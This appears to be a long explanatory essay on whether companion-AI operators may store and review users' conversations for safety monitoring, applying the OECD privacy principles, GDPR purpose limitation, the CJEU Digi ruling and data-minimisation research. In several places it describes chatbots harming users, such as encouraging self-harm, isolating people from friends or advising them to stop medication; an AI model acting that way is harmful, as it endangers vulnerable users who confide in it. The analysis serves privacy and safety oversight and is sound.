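# Keeping companion-AI conversation logs for safety monitoring under the Fair Information Practices

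## Companion AI, its conversation logs and the Fair Information Practices

A companion AI is a chatbot with which a user has a personal relationship over many conversations, either because a company designed it for that or because the user treats it that way. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi sell chatbots for this purpose. The user picks or writes a character and comes back to it for friendship, romance, role-play or advice. Most people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, for search, writing and work, but some also talk to it about their marriages.

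The operator of a companion-AI service can keep a text record of everything the user and the chatbot write. Operators say they must keep these conversations to find out when the chatbot does harm, for instance by encouraging self-harm or making a lonely person more dependent on it. The Fair Information Practices, privacy principles that date from the 1970s and underlie most privacy law, favour limiting such records. Under them, an organisation should collect personal data for a stated purpose, take no more than that purpose needs, and not use the data for anything else. Whether an operator can monitor for harm and follow these principles depends a good deal on exactly what it stores and how it uses it, details that the word "logs" tends to obscure.

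### Who talks to companions, and about what

The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, which became law in 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across interactions. The definition excludes chatbots used only for customer service or business operations, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

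The test depends on what the system can do, whatever its maker advertises, so a general assistant with a warm manner and a memory arguably meets it. That seems right for privacy purposes, since people confide the same things to both. But the relationship is the product on a dedicated companion service, so most of the stored conversations are probably personal. A general assistant's logs mix confidences with recipes and spreadsheets, and the user may have opened the account for help with such practical tasks.

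Estimates of how many people use chatbots as companions depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. In the same survey, 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Three months later, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center reported a much larger figure, 27% of internet-using US adults, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). But it counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement and advice on personal matters. Only 9% of the people it counted had used one for romantic chat.

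Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of adults had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. The usual figure for US teenagers is 72%, from a 2025 survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, but that survey counted ChatGPT as well as the dedicated apps, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Pew's 4%, or around ten million Americans, is the safest minimum estimate for adults because the question was narrow and the sample large.

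Most people who confide in a chatbot probably do not do so on a companion app. In the Elon survey, 83% of the people counted had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures cover use for any purpose, so they do not prove where people confide, but they suggest that a rule written only for dedicated companion services would miss a large share of the intimate material.

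The logs contain intimate material. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 39% of these users had told an AI things they would not tell other people. One wrote, "I talk to it about how depressed I really am." Only 31% had complete or a lot of trust that their conversations were private and confidential. A fair number of people therefore seem to confide in systems whose privacy they doubt, which makes it hard to treat what they share as consent to whatever the operator does next.

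### What an operator can store

The language model in a chatbot retains nothing from one exchange to the next. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy profession's trade association, Zweifel-Keegan calls such models "stateless" and stresses that the app around the model stores any information that carries over. Every stored item therefore reflects a design decision that an operator could have made differently.

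A conversation log consists of the message text, from both the user and the chatbot, and the account and device data tied to it, such as a name, an age, an email address and the IP address from which the user connected. The stored text may be longer than what the user saw. Many chatbots work through hidden intermediate steps, in which the software looks up facts about the user and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Zweifel-Keegan thinks developers probably store these steps too, in some form.

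Companion apps also create records from the log that can remain after it is deleted. A memory entry is a short item that the app saves so that the chatbot can refer to it weeks later. It is often stored as an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software find entries close in meaning to a new message. Zweifel-Keegan warns that personal information in this form is hard to delete. A safety score is a label or number that marks suspected risk in a message, a conversation or a user. It is assigned by a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. When staff review a flagged conversation, their notes are another record and may summarize what the user said. If an operator deletes a transcript but keeps a memory entry about the user's overdose, a high risk score and a moderator's notes, it still holds sensitive information that the user would expect to be gone.

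The last category is aggregate counts, such as the number of times the service showed a crisis-line notice in a month. A count over many users doesn't identify anyone, though a count of one in a small enough group might.

Character.AI kept such a collection, which the Illinois Attorney General described in *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) while opposing the company's bankruptcy sale. The sale still awaited court approval when *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) appeared on 2 December. The collection included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile, IP address and other metadata, and to risk scores for the users it had flagged. Those scores presumably began as a safety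 measure, but they also identify customers the company thought were in trouble.

### Live detection and retrospective review

Operators look for harm in two ways that have very different consequences for privacy. The first, live detection, is the automated checking of a message or reply as the user or the chatbot produces it. California's law, for example, requires an operator to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the protocol must include a notification that refers the user to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline. Software can do this without keeping a transcript, by classifying the incoming message, showing the notice and discarding the text.

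Retrospective review is the examination of stored conversations by software or people. Suppose a family complains that a chatbot talked their daughter out of seeing her friends. Perhaps no single reply looks alarming, and a reviewer would have to read several weeks of them to judge, which is impossible if the operator has deleted the text. Such a complaint is plausible, since 6% of the users in the Elon survey said their bot at times discourages them from talking with other people.

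Live checks and stored logs overlap more than their definitions suggest. A live check that writes a score to the user's account creates a stored record, and one that considers last week's messages requires keeping them. The distinction still matters because companies are often pressed to watch for harm without being told which method to use. In a 2025 letter to AI companies, which PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* quotes, state attorneys general wrote that the companies' access to data about user interactions made them "the most immediate line of defense" for children. An operator could read that as a demand for quick intervention or as a reason to build an archive. The following year, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia were in court to stop one such archive from being transferred on the proposed terms.

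### Where the Fair Information Practices come from

The principles grew out of concern about government and corporate databases. In 1972, Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, set up an advisory committee on automated personal data systems. One member was Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. People confided in ELIZA even though they knew it was a program. The committee heard more than 100 witnesses, and most of its members apparently felt little urgency at first.

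By the time they published the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, in July 1973, they had concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. They proposed a federal "Code of Fair Information Practice" on five principles:

- No record-keeping system for personal data may be secret.
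- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend their records.
- The organisation must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted the code to cover all automated personal data systems and to be enforced through criminal penalties and civil remedies. Congress passed the narrower Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the committee's report among the more significant influences on that Act and on other federal, state and local privacy laws.

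The international version came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, which adopted its Privacy Guidelines on 23 September 1980. The OECD wanted to protect privacy, but it also wanted to keep data moving between countries. In the preface to the original text, the OECD (1980) warned that differences between national privacy laws could hamper the flow of data across borders and seriously disrupt industries such as banking and insurance. The Guidelines were therefore meant as a common standard that would let data move, and they don't oppose data collection in general. They do include a principle missing from the five American ones, that there should be limits on what is collected.

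The OECD revised the Guidelines on 11 July 2013. The experts who prepared the revision saw no need to rethink the core principles and focused on putting them into practice. Under the revised Guidelines, for example, organisations should run a privacy management programme and notify the authorities of significant security breaches. The eight principles in the current text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy*, have almost the same wording as in 1980.

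| Principle | Paragraph | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | 7 | Limit collection, and obtain data lawfully, fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent. |
| Data quality | 8 | Keep data relevant to their purpose and, as far as the purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date. |
| Purpose specification | 9 | State the purpose no later than the moment of collection, and keep later uses compatible with it. |
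| Use limitation | 10 | Do not use or disclose data for anything else, unless the person consents or the law authorises it. |
| Security safeguards | 11 | Take reasonable precautions against loss, unauthorised access, misuse and disclosure. |
| Openness | 12 | Be open about what data exist, what they are mainly for and who controls them. |
| Individual participation | 13 | Let people find out what data exist about them, see the data, challenge them and have errors erased or corrected. |
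| Accountability | 14 | Make the data controller answerable for complying with the other seven. |

Two definitions in the Guidelines determine who and what the principles cover. A "data controller" is the party that decides about the contents and use of personal data. For a companion service, this will ordinarily be the operator, even if it rents its model from another company. "Personal data" means any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual, which includes transcripts, memory entries, safety scores and moderators' notes. Aggregate counts are normally the only data an operator stores that fall outside this definition.

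The Guidelines are a recommendation to governments and reach companies through the laws that governments make, so no company can be sued for breaking the Guidelines themselves. The laws that matter most for companion services are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the US rules on children's online privacy, and the privacy statutes of individual US states. The Guidelines and privacy laws influenced each other. The OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) calls the Guidelines the foundation for data protection laws globally, which slightly overstates the importance of the OECD's own work. By its own count, nine member countries, including Germany, Sweden and the United States, had passed privacy laws before the Guidelines existed. But the eight principles resemble the later statutes closely enough to be a fair place to start, with the statutes brought in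 where they are stricter or more exact.

### Scanning, keeping and for how long

"We need the logs for safety" runs together three claims that an operator would have to defend separately.

An operator that monitors companion-AI conversations for safety has to justify scanning them, keeping them, and how long it keeps them. Software that reads every message for signs of suicidal intent processes some of the most private text people write, even if it stores none of it, so the operator must have been open about the scanning and have a legitimate purpose for it. Whether the operator may keep what it has scanned depends mainly on purpose limitation (the purpose specification and use limitation principles taken together) and data minimisation (the rule that data be limited to what the purpose needs). The answer may differ between flagged and unflagged conversations, or between a transcript and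 a score. None of the eight principles contains a retention period, so any limit has to be based on the purpose, including how long a given harm takes to surface and how long somebody needs to investigate it. An operator might have a strong case for scanning every message, a reasonable one for holding flagged conversations for some weeks, and none for keeping the whole archive indefinitely.

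## Purpose limitation: is safety monitoring a permitted purpose?

The Fair Information Practices do not forbid an operator from checking its chatbot for harm, but purpose limitation restricts how it may use conversations it collected to let the chatbot answer. The operator can name safety monitoring as a purpose before the user starts typing, or it can show that monitoring is close enough to the purpose it did name. Whether either approach works depends on what the operator means by "safety", a word companies use for at least five different activities.

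### The OECD rule and its exceptions

Under paragraph 9 of the OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980), an organisation should specify its purposes by the time it collects personal data. It may later add only purposes that are "not incompatible" with the original ones, and it should specify each new purpose when it makes the change.

The double negative allows a later use that does not serve the original purpose, so long as it does not conflict with it. In the memorandum published with the Guidelines, the OECD's experts added that organisations should not introduce new purposes arbitrarily. They accepted that a purpose could be specified in a public declaration, a notice to the people concerned, a statute or a regulator's licence. An ordinary privacy policy can therefore be enough, if the operator publishes it in time. The experts gave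 no test of how precisely the purpose must be stated, and this is the main problem with "safety".

Paragraph 10 makes exceptions for consent and the authority of law. Consent to monitoring raises its own difficulties, particularly with children. A statute that required operators to keep transcripts would clearly provide legal authority, but one that only required them to protect users might not.

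Governments can also make exceptions to the principles as a whole, for reasons such as national security or public policy. Under paragraph 4, these exceptions should be as few as possible, and the public should know about them. The OECD's experts assumed that governments would make only exceptions "necessary in a democratic society", and they thought it enough for the public to know in general that certain files existed. However, an operator cannot exempt its own logs by deciding that child protection is a matter of public policy.

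### The European compatibility test

The GDPR has a stricter version of the same rule. Under Article 5(1)(b), a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) sets out how to judge compatibility when the new use is based on neither consent nor a law. Such a law must be necessary and proportionate, which paragraph 10 of the OECD text does not require.

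The factors in Article 6(4) closely follow the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The Working Party was an advisory body made up of the EU's data protection authorities, and it was interpreting the directive that preceded the GDPR. It named four factors:

- **The relationship between the purposes.** The greater the distance between the original purpose and the new one, the harder the new use is to justify.
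- **The context and people's reasonable expectations.** The question is what a reasonable person in the user's position would expect, given the service, the balance of power and how easily the user could go elsewhere.
- **The nature of the data and the impact on people.** Sensitive data leave less room for new uses. Benefits count as well as harms, and harms include the distress of losing control over private information.
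- **The safeguards.** Removing names, giving clearer notice or letting people object can make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

The GDPR splits the third factor in two, making five. Neither list gives weights for its factors, so two careful people could reach different answers on the same facts. The Working Party did, however, insist that a company cannot justify an incompatible use by changing its contract with the user or finding a new legal ground. It also worked through 22 examples, meant as illustrations of the method and not as rulings. Several are close to what chatbot operators do.

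### The Digi judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted these provisions in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). According to the judgment, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi had a server failure in April 2018 and copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. It forgot to delete the copy afterwards.

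In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who looks for security holes to report them, gained access to data on about 322,000 people. He sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi closed the hole, offered him a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, finding that it had stored identifiable data for nearly 18 months without a purpose.

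Digi challenged the fine, and a Budapest court asked the CJEU how to interpret the law. The judges held that storing a copy in a new database counts as further processing, even within one company, but that purpose limitation allows it where the new purpose is compatible. They required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and found a specific link here because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service that customers had contracted for. The testing was also within what those customers could legitimately expect. Nothing in the file showed that the data were sensitive or that the testing had harmed anyone, though the judges left the Hungarian court to verify this.

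Digi did worse on storage. The CJEU held that a company may not keep such a copy longer than the tests and corrections require, and that it made no difference that Digi had overlooked the copy. Processing that is lawful at the start can become unlawful once the company no longer needs the data.

The CJEU left the national court to apply these rules. According to the Budapest lawyer Halász in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court found in March 2023 that Digi's copy had a compatible purpose but that Digi had kept it far too long. The authority then set a new fine of 80 million forints. The OECD's experts had warned of this kind of accident in 1980, writing that organisations may lose control of data that no longer interest them, leading to theft or unauthorised copying.

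The Budapest court also suggested, by Halász's account, that meeting even one of the Article 6(4) factors may be enough. That reading seems too lenient. The CJEU listed the factors together, and the Working Party wanted companies to weigh them cumulatively. If one factor were enough, an operator could point to the link between chatting and safety monitoring and ignore that the data include people's accounts of wanting to die.

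Digi gives limited support to an operator that wants to copy conversations to investigate a fault. The CJEU had no sign that the data in that case were sensitive, whereas companion logs plainly are. Digi's purpose also had a clear end, since a company knows when it has repaired a server. "Monitoring for harm" has no such end, so an operator that gave this as its purpose could claim to need every conversation forever.

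### Five purposes called "safety"

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) shows how many uses the word "safety" can cover. OpenAI gives safety as a reason for analysing how people use its services, training models, disclosing data to authorities and keeping some data after a user has deleted it. It also lists preventing harm to users and monitoring content for misuse. OpenAI separates some of these uses in a table of purposes, but a user who agreed that OpenAI should "keep people safe" would still have agreed to very different uses of their data.

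Suppose a companion operator collected conversations only to run the chat and named no other purpose. Applied to five activities that companies call safety, the compatibility test gives roughly these answers:

| Purpose | What the operator does | Compatible with running the chat? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a user in danger now | Detects a suicidal message and shows a crisis line | Yes, for a response within the conversation |
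| Finding faults in the chatbot's behaviour | Reviews conversations in which the chatbot may have done harm | Yes, if nobody can use the copy against the user |
| Enforcing rules against users | Warns or suspends people who misuse the service | Sometimes, with notice and a way to correct mistakes |
| Training a safer model | Uses conversations as training data | Doubtful without consent |
| Reporting to police | Passes on conversations that suggest a crime | No, unless a law authorises it |

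Safety monitoring can help a user who is in danger now. If she writes that she has taken an overdose, the chatbot has to reply to her anyway, and the check only changes the reply. She benefits immediately. The Working Party gives the example of a carmaker that gets owners' details from a public vehicle register to warn them of a dangerous defect. The Working Party thought this use was likely to be compatible, largely because the warning was so clearly in the owners' interest.

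It was much more critical of a supermarket that searched loyalty-card records for customers who bought a lot of alcohol or fatty food and posted them health leaflets. Those customers would not have expected this, the inferences were sensitive, and the shop could have put the leaflets by the till. An operator that responds to what a user has just said resembles the carmaker, but one that searches months of old chats to list fragile people looks more like the supermarket, even if it means well.

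**Finding faults in the chatbot's behaviour.** Suppose that after an update a companion starts advising people to stop taking their medication. Reading some of the affected conversations is close to what Digi did, and users would presumably want it done. The sensitivity of the text counts against the operator, so the safeguards have to be stronger than Digi's. The most useful safeguard is what the Working Party called functional separation, which means the company ensures that it cannot use the data to make decisions about the individuals concerned. Someone studying the chatbot's replies rarely needs to know the user's name.

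If functional separation were applied strictly, a reviewer who came across a user in danger could do nothing to help her. The Working Party, writing about research and statistics, wanted to rule out good effects on particular individuals as well as bad ones. An operator that wants its reviewers to be able to help users in danger should name this as a separate purpose and keep a controlled way to identify them.

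Using conversation logs to enforce rules against users is harder to justify, though not impossible, because the operator is using the data against the person who supplied them. The Working Party accepted, on balance, that an electricity network could analyse smart-meter readings to catch people tampering with their meters. Preventing fraud followed from supplying and billing for energy, and the network had consulted regulators, informed its customers and set up a procedure for correcting errors. The Working Party did not accept that a company could install a security camera at its entrance and then use the recordings to show that the receptionist was neglecting the phone.

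Suspending someone who uses a companion to write threats to other people is fairly close to the electricity case. If the operator keeps a conversation because the user seemed suicidal and later cites it to ban her for sexual role-play, it is doing what the employer did with the camera. She also stands to lose a relationship she may value a great deal, and people who fear that may stop telling the chatbot when they are in trouble.

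**Training a safer model.** Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot*, a summary of research at the university, reports that all six companies studied trained on users' chats by default. Users may not expect this, even though it is common. Companies also tend to combine training with other purposes. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use conversations flagged for review both to enforce its rules and to train models for its trust and safety team.

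It matters which model the operator trains. Training a classifier to recognise suicidal messages is close to fault-finding. Training the companion itself on those messages is a bigger step, because it uses one person's confession to build a product that the company sells to everybody. The OECD's 2024 report on AI and privacy mentions the risk that models leak personal data. It also relays the French regulator's view that a developer must have a precise enough purpose for developing a system even if it does not yet know how the system will be used.

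An operator might call the training scientific research, which Article 5(1)(b) treats as compatible if the safeguards are adequate. The Working Party did not regard the equivalent clause in the old directive as a general permission. It thought that research on health data or data about children should in principle require consent, and companion logs contain a great deal of both.

In every example where companies' data went to the police, the Working Party found the use incompatible with the original purpose. These examples included telephone records that EU law then required companies to keep for counter-terrorism, and smart-meter data that police wanted to search for indoor cannabis farms. The new purpose was unrelated to the service, most of the people were not under suspicion, and the consequences could be severe. Only a clear, necessary and proportionate law could permit such uses, and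 it would have to specify, among other things, which data the authorities could use and who could see them.

These examples involve bulk collection or searching. Most users would probably accept that an operator should report a credible threat to kill a named person, and a narrow law could authorise such reports without allowing routine reporting on every user.

### The case for a general permission

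An operator might reply that this divides safety too finely. It could argue that users expect a safe product, that it told them at collection it would use their data for safety, and that monitoring benefits the people whose data it uses. If all three premises hold, safety monitoring as a whole looks like a permitted purpose.

The test concerns what users expect to happen to their data. They surely expect a safe product, but that doesn't mean they expect their conversations to be kept for monitoring. A driver expects the brakes to work and would still be shocked to learn that the manufacturer records conversations in the car. The Working Party noted that some services, such as diaries and life-logging apps, create an expectation of stricter confidentiality. A companion AI, which asks its users questions, is at least as intimate as a diary.

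An operator might point to fine print such as Character.ai's request that users leave sensitive personal information out of their interactions, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy* (2026), a record kept by a policy-tracking site. That is a strange request on a service people use for friendship and romance, and the Working Party gave more weight to the facts of a relationship than to its fine print. The objection to monitoring is much weaker when an automatic check leaves no record than when a stranger reads the transcript three months later.

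The premise that the operator stated its safety purpose at collection is the weakest of the three, because "safety" is too vague to count as a specified purpose. A company must describe a purpose in enough detail for others to tell which processing it includes. The Working Party therefore said that "IT-security purposes", "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. "Safety" is just as vague, since it could mean showing a user a helpline or giving her messages to the police. The Working Party even found a phrase in a bank's terms about preventing fraud and abuse of the financial system too general to specify a purpose, and doubted that including it gave the bank any extra freedom.

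The Working Party allowed companies to group related activities under one overall purpose and to put a short notice before a fuller one. The operator can therefore use "safety" as a heading if it specifies the separate purposes underneath. Leaving them vague would not help the operator, because a regulator would infer the purpose from the facts and from what users could reasonably expect. For a companion service, that would probably be little more than running the chat.

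Specifying the purpose precisely also helps because, according to the CJEU, compatibility becomes an issue only when the later purpose differs from the original one. An operator that properly specifies fault-finding as a purpose before it collects any data does not have to show afterwards that fault-finding is compatible with chatting. It must still meet the GDPR's other rules, including those on sensitive data.

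Monitoring serves the people whose data are used when it leads to a crisis notice. It serves them less when it is used to find faults in the system, because the person whose conversation exposed the fault has often been hurt already and the benefit goes to later users. Enforcement and police reports may leave the user worse off. The operator also has its own interest in the archive, which can help it defend a lawsuit.

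Benefiting the people whose data is used does not by itself make a new purpose compatible with the original one. In another of the Working Party's examples, a school gave pupils' contact details to a non-profit organisation that ran good courses on internet safety. The purpose was close to the school's own and the children stood to benefit, but the school could have told the parents about the courses itself, which pointed towards incompatibility. An operator that could protect users equally well without storing their conversations would face the same objection.

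The argument therefore supports using the logs for crisis response and fault-finding, which may be most of what the public wants from safety monitoring, but not a general right to use them for any purpose labeled "safety".

### A purpose statement that fails and one that passes

A typical vague statement might read:

> We may process your conversations to keep our services safe and secure, to prevent harm and to improve your experience.

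Neither a user nor a regulator could tell from this whether employees will read the user's messages, whether she could lose her account over them, or whether the messages will be included in a training set. They therefore could not tell when the company had broken its commitment.

The following version would probably pass:

> Software checks each message as you send it for signs that you may hurt yourself, so the chatbot can show you where to get help. If you report a reply, or our software detects one that may have encouraged self-harm, trained staff may read a copy of that conversation, without your name, to find and correct the fault. We delete the copy when they finish. We do not use it to suspend accounts, to advertise or to train the chatbot.

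It names two purposes, specifies what triggers each, and rules out the uses people are most likely to fear. It also sets an end point for the fault-finding, which "monitoring for harm" lacks. An operator that also wanted to enforce rules, train models or report crimes would have to describe and justify each purpose separately.

Stating a narrow purpose gives the operator less flexibility. An operator that promised to look only for self-harm might discover a year later that its chatbot was isolating people from their friends. Under Paragraph 9, it can specify a new purpose when it makes the change, provided that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Looking for another kind of fault in the same chatbot very likely is compatible. The operator would have to tell users about the change, but that seems a small burden.

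Even the better statement leaves open how much of a conversation the staff need to see. To judge a reply that encouraged self-harm, they may need the whole conversation or only the few messages around that reply.

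## Data minimisation: how much data a safety purpose can justify

Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs for its purpose, governs how much of a conversation staff may see. The rule is hard to apply to companion-AI logs because nobody knows in advance which of a user's messages will matter for safety.

### Where the rule comes from

The OECD Guidelines never use the term "data minimisation". Lawyers derive the rule from two of the eight principles, though neither mentions a minimum. In the current text, the OECD (2013) calls for "limits to the collection of personal data" in paragraph 7 and for data relevant to their purpose in paragraph 8.

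The original OECD Guidelines came close to including a minimisation rule. The memorandum published with them lists several kinds of limit that lawmakers might set, one of which was "possibly" to restrict collection to the minimum necessary for the specified purpose. The drafting group wanted lawmakers to end the "indiscriminate collection" of personal data. Its members were less sure about requiring data to be relevant, and some doubted that such a requirement belonged in a privacy text at all. The OECD's 2024 report on AI and privacy calls minimisation "implicit" in the Guidelines, which overstates how decided the group was.

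Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The directive before it required only that data not be excessive, and Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, consider the newer wording somewhat stricter. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, quote the GDPR alongside California's privacy statute, which applies a similar standard to the collection, use, retention and sharing of data. Under that statute, a company has to justify keeping a message as well as collecting it.

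Relevance is usually the easiest of the three requirements to apply. Biega and Finck give the example of a shop that asks for customers' full dates of birth to recommend products. Those dates are irrelevant unless the recommendations are based on astrology. A companion user's age may well be relevant to whether a sexual reply was harmful, but her IP address almost certainly isn't.

### Too little data also fails

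The word "adequate" sets a minimum. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains it as "sufficient to properly fulfil your stated purpose", and adds that data which do not help achieve the organisation's purpose are probably inadequate. The OECD's experts similarly suggested in 1980 that data should be good enough to yield reliable information.

Suppose an operator tries to store less data by keeping users' messages but deleting the chatbot's replies. Its staff can read that a user felt worse each week, but they can't tell whether the chatbot contributed. The operator has kept the more private half of the conversation and can't use it to find faults in the chatbot. It should either keep some of the replies or stop keeping the messages for this purpose.

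Even under a data minimisation rule, the minimum needed for a safety purpose can sometimes be more data than has been collected. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021) gives the example of a dataset with too little information about an under-represented group to support conclusions about it. Similarly, a monitoring system tested mostly on adults writing in English might miss a teenager's slang for self-harm, and fixing this could require collecting more examples from teenagers.

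Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, instead takes "adequate" to mean that the processing must be proportionate. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the German text of the GDPR, which uses "angemessen", a word that can have either meaning. The difference matters little in practice, because an operator that keeps useless data will fail the necessity requirement anyway. Even on the ICO's reading, the minimum amount of data depends on the purpose, so adequacy does not by itself oblige an operator to monitor anyone.

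### The smallest dataset that still works

Computer scientists have tried to turn the legal rule into something they can calculate. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, took a service that recommends films from users' past ratings. They defined minimisation as finding the smallest number of ratings per user, *k*, for which

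average quality with all ratings − average quality with *k* ratings ≤ λ

where λ is the loss of quality that the service will accept. They called this global minimisation. In a stricter version, per-user minimisation, the inequality must hold for each user separately.

The study tested the idea on about 2,500 users of a film-rating site. Limiting the software to at most 15 ratings per user withheld 79% of the data on average. With one common method and ratings picked at random, the typical prediction error rose only from 0.818 to 0.828, on a scale where ratings run from 0.5 to 5. But the averages concealed substantial losses for some individuals, so the stricter version allowed much less deletion. The software had also learned from the complete ratings of another 70% of users, so the service could collect little from some people because it already held a great deal of data about others.

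Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, looked for the fewest data entries that would keep the drop in a model's performance within a set limit. They allowed any single entry to be deleted, so one person's record could keep a field that another person's lost. On a bank's marketing data, they could delete more than four-fifths of the dataset with a 2% drop in accuracy.

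Both results suggest that organisations collect a lot they don't need, but they concern films and bank marketing, where missing some data does little harm. Biega and colleagues point out that random selection gives an average picture of each user, because whatever is common in the full record tends to appear in the sample. Harmful replies are presumably uncommon, so a random tenth of the messages in a user's log would show fairly well how she spends her evenings with the chatbot but would probably miss the one reply that told her to stop taking her medication.

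For safety monitoring, data minimisation has to mean keeping the least data that lets an operator detect a given harm, occurring at a given rate, with a given confidence. No one can say how much data is enough until the harm, the rate and the confidence level are all specified.

If a fault affects a share *p* of conversations and staff review *n* conversations chosen at random, the chance that they see no example of the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to 5%, they need to review roughly 3/*p* conversations, or about 3,000 if the fault affects one conversation in a thousand and about 300,000 if it affects one in a hundred thousand. This assumes that a single conversation reveals the fault and that the reviewer always recognises it, so the real numbers would be higher.

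How much data a safety purpose can justify depends on how rare the fault being looked for is, and hardly at all on how big the service is. An operator with 20 million users does not need a larger sample than one with a million to find the same fault, so having many users is a poor reason to keep a large archive.

An operator can show that a fault exists by checking a sample of conversations, but to find everyone the fault has hurt, it has to check them all. It can do this without keeping them. Biega and colleagues' stricter definition applies to this second aim, because good average performance does not help a person the system missed. An operator that says only that it wants to "detect harm" has not specified which aim it has, and the difference could be several million transcripts.

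### What an operator can cut

The amount of text is only one thing to minimise. Staab and colleagues distinguish between keeping fewer records, keeping less in each record and transforming records into another form, such as embeddings. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, adds how closely the data are associated with a person and who has access to them. For companion logs, that gives an operator at least six things to cut:

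| What to cut | Full archive | Smaller version | What the operator may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Everyone | Flagged or reported conversations, or a random sample | Harms that nobody reports and software misses |
| Text kept | Every message | The messages around a suspect reply | Context that changes what the reply meant |
| Linkage across sessions | All of a user's conversations, joined together | Each conversation on its own | Patterns that develop over weeks |
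| Identifiability | Name, email address and IP address | A random code, or nothing | The ability to contact or help the user |
| People with access | Any employee or contractor | A few trained reviewers | Speed, and second opinions |
| Time | No end date | Until the investigation closes | Harms that come to light late |

The right-hand column shows why a single cut to the data is rarely enough and cutting everything is rarely possible. To investigate whether a chatbot turned a user against her friends, staff need to link her sessions but may not need her name. To send help to someone in danger, they need to know who the person is but can do without last month's conversations.

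Reducing data in only one way can also leave a person almost as exposed as before. Staab and colleagues note that keeping fewer people's records reduces the risk to the population but not to the people whose records remain. Ganesh and colleagues found that an attacker could often reconstruct deleted entries from the remaining ones, because facts about a person are often correlated. They concluded that minimisation as the laws define it does not reliably provide the privacy people expect from it.

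Their datasets consisted mostly of tables and images, and conversation is probably harder to anonymise. A user who mentions her street, her employer and her sister's wedding has identified herself, even if the operator deletes the name field from her account. An operator that wants to keep transcripts without identities also has to cut text or remove the links between records.

The ICO gives the example of a debt collector that, while looking for one person, gathers information about several people with similar names. Once it has ruled someone out, it should delete most of that person's data and keep just enough to avoid contacting them again. An operator that has checked a conversation and found nothing wrong is in much the same position. It might need to count the conversation, but it has no obvious need to keep the contents.

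### Three questions, in order

The test that European lawyers use for proportionality makes these choices easier. Under this test, an operator asks whether keeping the data serves the purpose, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the remaining intrusion is proportionate to the benefit. Helbing finds the same three steps in the three requirements of Article 5(1)(c). The OECD's 2024 report describes a similar test for companies that rely on their "legitimate interests" to process data: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be needed for it, and the interference with people's rights must not be disproportionate.

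In the earlier example, after an update, a companion starts advising people to stop taking their medication. The operator proposes to keep every user's conversations from the month after the update.

The transcripts would serve the purpose, since the bad advice is in them. The users' payment details would not, and they drop out here.

The proposal probably fails on the second question. Software could pick out the conversations that mention medicines, and the operator could keep those along with a small random sample to find out what the software missed. This alternative would have to work about as well as the proposal. If it found only half of the cases, the operator could fairly say it was not a substitute. The European Commission's *How much data can be collected* sets the standard at what is "reasonably feasible", so difficulty is relevant, though mere inconvenience presumably isn't.

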